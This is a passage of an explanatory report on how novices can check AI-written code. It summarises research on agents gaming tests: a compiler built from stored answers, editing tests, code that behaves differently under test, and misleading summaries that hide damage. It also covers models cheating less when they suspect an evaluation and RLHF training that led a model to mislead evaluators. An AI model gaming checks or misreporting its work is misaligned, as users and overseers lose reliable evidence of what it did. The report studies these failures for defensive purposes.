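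In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) has one model write a first set of tests, then gives the surviving mutants to a "critic" model, which writes tests to kill them. Otterson tried to isolate what these extra rounds add. In an earlier experiment, each method started from its own first set of tests, so a lucky start could have explained the difference. For a second experiment, Otterson published the plan in advance and had the critic start from a saved set of tests each time.

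He did this five times for each of four Python programs. When the critic was Claude Sonnet 5, the same model that had written the first tests, it killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%. The average was 50% for one program and 99% for another, so the overall figure is at best a rough guide to results elsewhere. Each additional kill cost about 2.4 cents.

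OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, a critic from another company, killed on average about 18 percentage points more of the surviving mutants than Claude did. But a single run accounted for 59% of the additional kills. In that run, two of Claude's replies didn't count because one had broken a formatting rule and the other had hit a length limit. The same kind of limit had ruined an earlier analysis by silently cutting off Claude's longer replies, which produced what looked like overwhelming evidence for GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of that effect disappeared when Otterson corrected the error. These results are weak support for paying for a second company's model as a critic.

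A novice can interpret some mutation results without help, such as a score of zero. In the first experiment, one program's existing tests killed none of its 255 mutants, because no test loaded the file. But interpreting a score of 78% takes an expert, since Otterson did not try to identify equivalent mutants.

A more serious problem for someone who doesn't know whether the program works is that Otterson's loop keeps a new test only if the current program passes it. Meta's system and the one by Wang, Xu and colleagues follow the same rule. This makes sense for established software, where a test that fails is usually wrong. But suppose the AI has delivered H2 and the critic writes a test that [Eli, Eli, Fay] must become [Eli, Fay]. H2 fails the test, so the loop discards it. The loop keeps the tests that expect Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee, and the mutation score goes up.

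The secretary should therefore ask for the discarded tests before she looks at the score. For each test, the AI can list the input, the answer the test expected and the answer the program gave. Many of the expected answers will be wrong, as they were in the SciPy, Qiskit and pandas experiment. She can dismiss those one by one, and she can see within seconds that a list containing Eli and Fay should not come back as Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee.

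## Experiments in which an AI is optimised to pass a check

Otterson's loop kept a test only if the program passed it. Coding agents usually do the reverse, changing the program until it passes the tests. This often produces a good program, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence that the program works, even when the tests are sound.

Suppose people ask an AI for 100 programs, and it can write 60 of them correctly. Its attempts at the other 40 are always wrong, but one in ten of those attempts passes the tests by luck. With one attempt each, 60 right programs and 4 wrong ones pass, so 94% of the passing programs are right. With the same tests but up to ten attempts each, the chance that a wrong program passes rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. About 26 wrong programs then pass along with the 60 right ones, so only 70% of the passing programs are right.

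A real agent can do better than luck because it gets feedback on which test failed and can tailor its next attempt to that test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the general pattern in which a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to check.

### SpecBench and its hidden tests

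Held-out tests are tests that the AI never sees, so it can't aim at them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used them in *SpecBench* to find out how reliable a perfect score on visible tests is. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, each with a written specification. The smallest is to write a program that reads a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest is to write the core of an operating system, which takes about 110,000 lines.

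Each task has two test suites. The visible tests, 59 per task on average, check one feature at a time, and the agent can run them again and again. The held-out tests, 93 on average, combine the same features as a real user would. Every task also has a reference program that passes both suites, so none of them is impossible. The result for each program is a single number:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

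Suppose the secretary's program must also skip blank entries and list members by joining date. Visible tests in this style would check the three features separately. A held-out test would use one messy list that needs all three.

Every model reached near-perfect scores on the visible tests, but the held-out scores were often much lower. In one comparison, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores. Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. (The abstract gives 28 points and doesn't mention that the figure describes the worst runs rather than typical ones.) The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Size is still a poor predictor of the gap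 for any single program, since it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. Someone comparing these models by their visible scores would have seen almost no difference. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may well do better.

The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run. One agent worked out the right outputs for the visible tests in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table, so its "compiler" translated nothing. This is H2 on a large scale. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

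Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the version with the best visible score, which was the table. Someone watching only that score would have seen it jump from 53% to 97% when the program became useless.

Zhao and colleagues found that giving the agents more time to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap. When they let the agents see tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others.

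### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues call this number the "reward hacking gap" and treat anything above zero as gaming. Their examples suggest a broader reading. The last row of the table is a made-up program that fails every test.

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
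| Database whose features don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| Program that does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The database could join two tables and group rows, but it couldn't group the rows of a joined table because the two features didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. They found that such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare. A human programmer who built the features one by one and ran out of time could deliver a database with the same flaw.

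This design makes gaming hard to isolate, because the held-out tests are harder than the visible ones as well as hidden from the agent. Isolating it would require hidden tests that are no harder than the visible ones, as [Eli, Eli, Fay] is no harder for the secretary's program than her demo. If her program passes the demo and fails on that list, it has been fitted to the demo, but a program that passes every easy test and fails the hard ones may just be unfinished. The tasks where the gap barely moved also point to unfinished work, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that some combinations are difficult to build.

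Claude's C Compiler is a clearer example. Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and nobody used SpecBench's tests during development, so Opus can't have gamed them. The compiler still has a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap comes from faulty programs that it accepted but should have rejected. Its developers had relied on a well-known suite of more than 900 tests, none of which checks for such rejections. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it seems more natural to call it the result of an incomplete set of tests.

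A gap of zero isn't a good sign by itself either. On the compiler task, the runs with no gap produced programs that didn't work at all. The held-out score is therefore the figure to look at first.

The secretary should reject the program whether the agent gamed the tests or failed honestly, but the difference matters more when she chooses what to test. Almost any new list will expose a program that returns stored answers, but finding features that fail only in combination takes an input that uses them together. Her real membership file, with its blanks, repeats and odd dates, is probably a better test of those combinations than several tidy examples.

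### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed most of the doubt about whether an agent had gamed its tests. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, the described task might be to write a program that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the program classifies 7 as not prime. They told the agents to follow the description if it conflicted with the tests, so an agent that passes has broken its instructions, and the ideal pass rate is zero.

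The tests were changed in two ways. In the "one-off" tasks, one test expected a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" tasks, the tests expected both the right answer and a wrong one for the same input. The conflicting tasks are better evidence because no ordinary program can give two different answers to the same input, whereas an agent could pass a one-off task by sincerely treating the test as a correction to the description.

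On 349 repair tasks in large existing projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 short puzzles, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to, and others wrote code that behaved differently when it was being tested. The repair tasks came from a collection that OpenAI has since abandoned, citing major problems with it in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the large differences between conditions.

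| Change to the set-up | Tasks | GPT-5 pass rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stop and explain if a test looks wrong | Conflicting puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| A similar instruction | Conflicting repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Option to hand the task back to a person | Conflicting repairs | 54% | 9% |

The last change, letting the agent hand the task back, is the most interesting for a novice, because an agent that must submit something has no honest way to finish an impossible task. The effect was similar for OpenAI's o3, whose rate fell from 49% to 12%, but much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. The secretary can easily add her own version, such as "If you can't do part of this, or my example looks wrong, stop and tell me." She shouldn't count on the same improvement, though, because these were 2025 models.

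Asking a second AI to look for gaming was less reliable. Two Claude models caught 86 to 89% of the cases on the puzzles but only 42 to 65% on the repairs. One accepted a change that contradicted the task because the agent had explained it as support for older versions of the software. A novice would have had no reason to question that explanation, though an expert might have.

Zhong and colleagues report that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In SpecBench, by contrast, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A stronger model is more likely to finish a difficult SpecBench task properly, which narrows the gap. An impossible task can't be passed honestly, so greater skill can only help a model pass it by cheating.

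*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models took shortcuts when asked to make real programs faster, including removing features to make a program look faster. This suggests the problem isn't limited to artificial evaluations, which the paper reasonably criticises because real users rarely give an AI contradictory tests.

### Newer models

More recent models appear to game tests less. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives results on the company's own set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for the older Opus 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

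By November, measured cheating rates were lower still. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average across a set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But there was also a new reason to doubt the low rates. On one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

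If a model behaves better when it has signs that someone is testing it, published rates of misbehaviour will be too low for ordinary use. peralice's experiment took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It fits with a figure from Anthropic's own audit, cited by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of this influence.

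Some of Fable 5.2's descriptions of its own work were also wrong. It reported numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solution did. peralice at first believed the descriptions and suspected a fault in the grading. The secretary would have only the description, so she should judge the program by what it does with her lists.

### Why models do it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) traces some of this behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader and its users or developers wanted different things. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Toward a Science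 of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as seeking reward.

Preventing this in training isn't getting easier. Anthropic has said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

*Why do models task game* (2026) examines "task gaming" in a realistic job. Task gaming means taking actions that seem to complete a task but don't, which is close to what this report calls vacuous work. In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. If it failed, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the work marked as a draft. The automatic check on speed and appearance was switched off.

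In one run, the model met the time limit by changing the chart. It wrote several times in its reasoning that no automatic check would catch this, and once described the likely result as "terrible". It then marked the work as ready and, in describing its changes, mentioned the faster loading but not the damaged chart. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs. The study also found that the model's beliefs about oversight affected whether it gamed a task, which is evidence that the gaming was not just a clumsy habit.

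When models misreported their work, their reasoning often showed no sign that they planned to. They went straight from something like "Let me summarize what I've done" to a misleading summary. Even a user who could read and follow all of a model's reasoning would miss such cases.

### Training a model on the tests people write

In all of these experiments, a program did the checking. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model can also get better at passing checks by people. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss certain errors, training may favour answers with those errors.

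For programming, Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they studied how people check programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded their model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, out of an average of 34. This crude reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the humans themselves.

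Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts of any kind | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted as right | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs hardly rose. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator tried.

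The programs also became harder to read. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full test set and the trained model's passed only 32.6%. Evaluators could see from the first program's code that it missed a condition. They couldn't follow the second program's code, so they wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed them all.

Apart from any criticism of the training, the evidence has limits. With ten evaluators, the increase in errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The model was small, with about seven billion parameters. The evaluators could program, whereas novices would often have only their first few examples to judge by.

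### The critique

Wen and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on answering questions about long stories. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on the work but found serious problems with this experiment, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut each story off after a few hundred words. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument for one of them, not the story. So the model being trained usually had too little information to work out the right answer, and the reward model had too little to check it. Training could therefore reward little except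 a convincing argument. When they reran the original set-up, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the set-up by giving both models the full story, switching to a newer model that could handle long texts, and having it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up.

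In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that didn't see the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but the original pattern, in which reward rises as accuracy falls, didn't return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole cause, although they write in their summary that the pattern is "entirely due" to it. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must have mattered too.

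Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long inputs is common in widely used training software and that companies with less computing power may still do it. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that what counts as unintended is debatable.

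The second point is a fair defence of using a hurried judge, and a table in the original paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But that point doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model that had to answer. A model that can't find the right answer can only learn to sound right, which isn't what most people mean by ordinary training. The story experiment is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF normally does.

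The case against the programming experiment is weaker, partly because the critics tested it less. They didn't repeat the training for this task or the human evaluations for either task. Their smaller checks showed that the experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

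Another experiment in the original paper supports them on that. Wen and colleagues trained a second programming model, rewarding it only when its program passed all the tests for a problem. Its programs were correct more often, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs rose much less. The length limits were probably the same in both runs. If so, they can't explain the difference, and the weak two-test reward is the more probable cause.

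The experiment supports a narrower finding, that a model trained to pass the simplest tests learned to write wrong programs that also passed the simple tests people thought of themselves. The researchers chose that reward deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that commercial models have learned the same thing. It does give the secretary a reason to try a less obvious example than the first one that comes to mind, such as an empty list or her longest one.

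### Keeping some examples back

Hiding tests from the agent works well against gaming. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on their impossible tasks fell almost to zero. The agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, because agents use visible tests to work out what the user expects. Letting the agents read the tests but not change them preserved their performance. This helped most with models that cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't stop other kinds of gaming.

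The secretary can get most of both benefits by splitting her examples. She puts the demo in her request, so that her meaning is clear, and holds back [Eli, Eli, Fay] until she has the program. She only needs to know the right answer for one more short list, which takes no technical skill.

Held-back examples are very good at exposing stored answers but much less good at finding occasional bugs, because a program that is wrong less often is more likely to pass them. If a program fails on a share f of all lists, and she tries k lists chosen at random, it passes all of them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. H2 is wrong on nearly every list, so one example is enough. A program that is wrong on one list in five would pass three examples 0.8³, or 51%, of the time.

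They also have to stay hidden from the agent. NIST, the US standards institute, found agents solving hacking challenges by searching the web for published solutions, in some cases finding the exact secret answer. The secretary's example is unlikely to be online, but an agent with access to her computer could read it if she saved it in the same folder as the program.

An example also stops being held out once she shows it to the AI. If the program fails on [Eli, Eli, Fay] and she pastes that list into the chat, the AI can tailor the program to it, and the next version might be H2 with a second stored answer. She should ask for the repair and then test the program on a list the AI hasn't seen, such as [Gus, Hal, Gus].

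## Studies of novices judging AI work without special tools

Giving the program [Gus, Hal, Gus] would expose H2 at once, but the secretary has to think of doing it. She is more likely to read the AI's explanation, glance at a result and ask the AI to fix anything that looks odd. Several research teams have studied how well people judge AI work this way, though most of their participants were students who had learned some programming.

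The studies measure three abilities: understanding code, finding a flaw, and getting the AI to fix a flaw by describing it. People can be good at one and poor at another. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a game like tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their code, and the others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users built websites that met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Among the agent users, weaker programmers built websites about as good as those of stronger programmers but understood them less.

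### Business staff reading explanations

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied the participants most like the secretary. These ten people worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Llama 3.1, an AI model from 2024, had carried out eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical TV company. Without seeing the code, participants read a plain-language account of the methods and results and listed any shortcomings, including steps the AI had left out.

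To make participants careful, the researchers warned them in highlighted text on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and required them to restate the AI's methods in their own words before criticising them. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment. Even so, participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision.

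| What the AI had to do | What was wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tried only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays | A minority |
| Add new factors that help predict sales | It left out important ones | Nobody |
| Find the settings that maximise sales | It never went beyond past values, such as the highest past spending on advertising | Nobody |

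Virk and Liu think participants had difficulty applying ordinary knowledge to an unfamiliar technical text. Lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain these results, since marketing staff know that holidays affect sales, and anyone could spot the pricing flaw by comparing the question with the answer. Participants also found many technical flaws, and about 72% of the flaws on the study's list involved data science. Some people judged the method only in broad terms, like the marketing associate who thought it productive to pit two models against each other. A chief marketing officer complained that without data or an illustration "we're just supposed to trust the results".

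Every task contained at least one flaw, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. Someone who complained about every analysis would have lost nothing, and the warnings and the bonus may have encouraged people to complain. At least one objection was mistaken, from a real estate manager who wanted more data for testing the model than for building it. False alarms can do harm, because a novice who rejects sound work may ask the AI to fix something that was already right.

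### Breaking the explanation into steps

Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to see in long paragraphs, and that readers couldn't imagine what else the AI might have done. They recruited 18 more people with similar backgrounds. This time every explanation was a numbered list of steps. For half of each person's tasks, the list also gave two alternatives to each step, such as other ways to measure a model's errors.

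When shown only the steps, 8 of 9 people noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. When shown the steps and the alternatives, only 4 of 9 noticed. These groups are very small, and chance alone would produce a gap as wide as that between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 about one time in seven. The second survey also used newly generated AI answers, so the layout wasn't the only change. The steps alone made a substantial difference only for this flaw.

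The alternatives had mixed effects. On three tasks, including the pricing one, people found fewer flaws when they had alternatives to read, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and the flaws were simple. On four others, they found the most flaws with alternatives, but those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that the extra text may have made people think harder, and treat this as early evidence.

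The secretary can easily ask an AI for numbered steps in plain words and compare each step with her request. But this helps only if the explanation is accurate. Virk and Liu checked every explanation against the code and corrected it where necessary. An accurate explanation of H2 would be "returns Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee whatever list you give it", which she would reject immediately. An AI that delivers H2 may instead describe the program she asked for, and a clear layout would make that false description easier to believe. Some models in the experiments on gaming gave similarly misleading summaries of their own work.

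### Missing parts are harder to notice than wrong ones

In the first survey, people flagged explicit errors more often than omissions. They may therefore miss vacuous work, since its main fault is that something is missing.

AI reviewers seem to have a similar weakness. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A second AI may therefore not catch what the secretary overlooks, though reviewing a psychology paper differs from checking a program, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms either.

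Omissions are easier to find with a list of what should be there. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems each build four web applications and extend them in stages. The researchers wrote down what they expected before the AI produced anything, then checked every version by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, and every system and every application had at least one. Two of the systems built task boards with an area labelled "Move a card here to set aside", where dropping a card did nothing. Another application lost the user's list of speakers when the user reloaded the page.

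Users can catch these vacuous features without reading code, but they have to try each one and check its effect, not only the message on the screen. Vir and colleagues give the example of a shop that announces "Discount applied!" but leaves the total unchanged. A user who reads only the message will accept the feature. The researchers did the checking themselves, so their results don't show how many novices would look at the total.

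*Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) collected journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI. The students rated 82% of the outputs as perfect. When they did intervene, 74% of the cases involved output that didn't suit their project, for example because it was too general or incomplete, and only 17% involved an error. Nobody checked whether the "perfect" outputs were right, and the course concentrated on design, where suitability matters a lot. Still, the results suggest that beginners more readily ask whether the output is what they wanted than whether it is true. Asking that can help them notice a misread request, but not a stored answer that looks exactly like what they wanted.

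### Predicting what AI-written code will do

The obvious way to check an AI's explanation of its code is to read the code. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well beginners can do this, using 32 students at Northeastern University who had completed one introductory course using Python. Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160.

In each task, students first read a description of a program and worked out the right output for three inputs. They then read code that an AI had written for the same problem and predicted what the code would return for those inputs. Half of the AI's programs had bugs, so the two sets of answers could differ. To succeed at either part, a student had to get all three outputs right.

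Students understood 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. In 55 of the 160 tasks, they understood what the program should do but misunderstood what it did. They understood correct programs much more often than faulty ones.

One program was supposed to reverse the letters of each word and then sort the list, turning [cat, dog] into [god, tac]. The faulty version reversed each word again after sorting, so it would return [dog, cat]. A student who knows the task and skims the code will predict [god, tac] and miss the extra line.

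This seems to have happened often. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for the description and the code at least once when the code did something else. The researchers had reminded the students that the code might contain bugs, and only three said afterwards that they had assumed it was right.

Many students also couldn't read parts of the code. Eighteen came across Python features they didn't know, 13 were confused by functions from Python's library, and seven had trouble with basic ideas such as a function that calls itself. Sixteen felt that a program was wrong but couldn't predict its output, although ten of them could say where it departed from the description. The AI, Code Llama, wrote compact code in a professional style that introductory courses often don't teach. Zi and colleagues found no clear effect of the code's comments or complexity, but with 32 students they could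 easily have missed one.

These results don't show that the secretary would misjudge two thirds of AI programs, because the students had to run the code in their heads, whereas she can press a button and see the output. The tasks also contained real attempts at a solution, not stubs like `return []`, which would probably confuse very few of these students. H2 could mislead more of them, because a student who assumes that it works will correctly predict [Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee] for the demo list.

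### Confident and wrong

In another experiment, people could run the code as well as read it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 Python users six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it was wrong and failed the checks that came with the task. In the last two it had a "silent defect", meaning it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

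Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate was 17% for people who called themselves beginners, 39% for the intermediate group and 57% for advanced programmers, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A task counted as a success only if the participant repaired the defect, so some may have noticed a problem they couldn't solve. Others ran generic tests that could not have revealed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

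When people missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. This was nearly as high as their confidence when they succeeded, so it was almost useless as a warning. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. People also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 on the others, but part of that difference must be time spent on the repair itself.

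The secretary could therefore ask herself whether she has tried anything that might have failed, instead of how sure she feels. If she has only rerun the demo, she has learned nothing about H2.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In tasks that came directly after a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These are small subgroups, and across the whole experiment the rate was about the same before and after a visible failure. Seeing the results of their own work may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of that increase. Average confidence hardly changed.

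People who already know how to program can be overconfident too. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions. They accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally sure in both cases. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more confident.

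People can also be modest about their ability in general and still trust the program in front of them. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 33 software students close to graduation answered questions about a project they had built with agents. Only 36% thought they could tell whether generated code was correct, while 58% thought they could notice when an agent departed from their instructions. The survey didn't test whether they could do either.

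### Repairing a fault that someone else has found

The largest of these studies, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), involved 917 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland. The students asked an AI for short programs in the language C, such as one that counts the negative numbers in a list. If the AI's program was wrong, the student received it unchanged. If it was correct, the platform first had the AI plant a small bug in it, such as one that counted every negative number twice.

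The platform ran hidden tests on each program and showed the student any failure. So the study measures how students repair a fault once they know it exists, not how many would have noticed it without the tests. The analysis covers 2,636 sessions, each one student's work on one problem, and about 90% ended in a working program.

The table shows what happened after the first faulty program in a session.

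| | Planted bug | The AI's own error |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Student wrote a new prompt first | 31% | 52% |
| First response succeeded | 90% | 51% |
| Success among those who edited | 92% | 63% |
| Success among those who prompted | 88% | 43% |

The 88% overstates the students' skill at prompting. A new prompt counted as successful if the AI's next program was correct before the platform planted another bug in it. The AI had just solved the same problem, so almost any sensible prompt would have worked again. The 43% is more relevant to a novice, who can't edit code and has to rely on prompts. It isn't quite comparable with the 63% for editing, because students could edit and rerun the code several times but had only one prompt to get it right. The AI was also a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and newer models would probably respond better.

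When the AI had made its own error, students often responded by specifying the form the function should take or adding requirements they had left out of the request. This suits vacuous work better than a hint about one line, because H1, H2 and H3 have no nearly correct code to adjust. Reporting "I gave you Gus, Hal and Gus, and you returned Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee" provides the same kind of evidence as the platform's failed test, but the secretary has to produce it herself, whereas the students received it automatically.

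A non-programmer can sometimes manage the whole process of building an application with AI. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a Romanian primary school teacher, one of its authors, built an application for managing school trips. She wrote a specification document, tested the result and had the AI fix the bugs, all in Romanian. She was already a skilled user of AI tools, and the application was the culmination of an online course on Google's AI. The case shows that this is possible, but it is a single success reported by the user herself, and nobody knows which faults she missed.

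### Building an application without seeing the code

Building a program by prompt alone takes describing the program, checking it and repairing it. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested 100 students from ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich to find out who does this well. All the students had taken an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming.

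Participants explored a working sample application, then tried to reproduce or extend it by writing prompts to Claude Sonnet 4. They could use the result and ask for changes, but never saw any code. One of the researchers then graded each feature without knowing whose work it was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.45 and the best was 0.83.

Students who scored higher on a computer science test tended to build better applications (r = 0.39), as did students who wrote a better short essay explaining a technical concept (r = 0.29). After controlling for general reasoning ability, the first correlation was still clear at 0.28, but the second fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. Together, the two skills accounted for 21% of the variation in application scores, so they are a weak guide to how any one person will do.

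Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science helps even when the code is hidden because it teaches people to break a problem into parts and gives them more precise vocabulary. Prompt quality correlated more strongly with the scores (r = 0.48) than either skill did. This is encouraging for the secretary, since she doesn't need to program to describe what she wants in clear parts, but a correlation can't show that learning to describe it that way would improve her results.

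Using AI regularly doesn't seem to teach people to check its work. In Zurich, students who used language models more often built slightly worse applications (r = −0.26). Zi and colleagues found no relationship between students' use of AI and their understanding of its code, and Dissanayake and colleagues found none between experience with agents and fixing silent defects.

These students also had a working program to compare with their own, which the secretary usually lacks. The platform reminded them of any features in the sample that they hadn't tried, and in all but three of 300 submissions they had tried every one. Their applications still fell well short. We can't tell why from the scores, because a student might have overlooked a missing feature, failed to describe it or run out of time. Counting the missing features that students knew about when they submitted would have separated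 failures to find a fault from failures to fix it.

### Whether anyone has tested vacuous work

None of these studies gave participants both working programs and programs like H1, H2 and H3, then counted how many of each the participants accepted. The studies used other kinds of faults.

| Study | Ability measured | Faults in the work | Help in finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu | Finding flaws | Poor or missing steps in an analysis | General warning |
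| Zi and colleagues | Understanding code | Bugs in genuine attempts | General reminder |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finding and repairing | Missed requirements and unusual inputs | None for silent defects |
| Pădurean and colleagues | Repairing | Small slips and the AI's own errors | Failed test |
| Thorgeirsson and colleagues | Describing, finding and repairing | Whatever the AI got wrong | Working sample |

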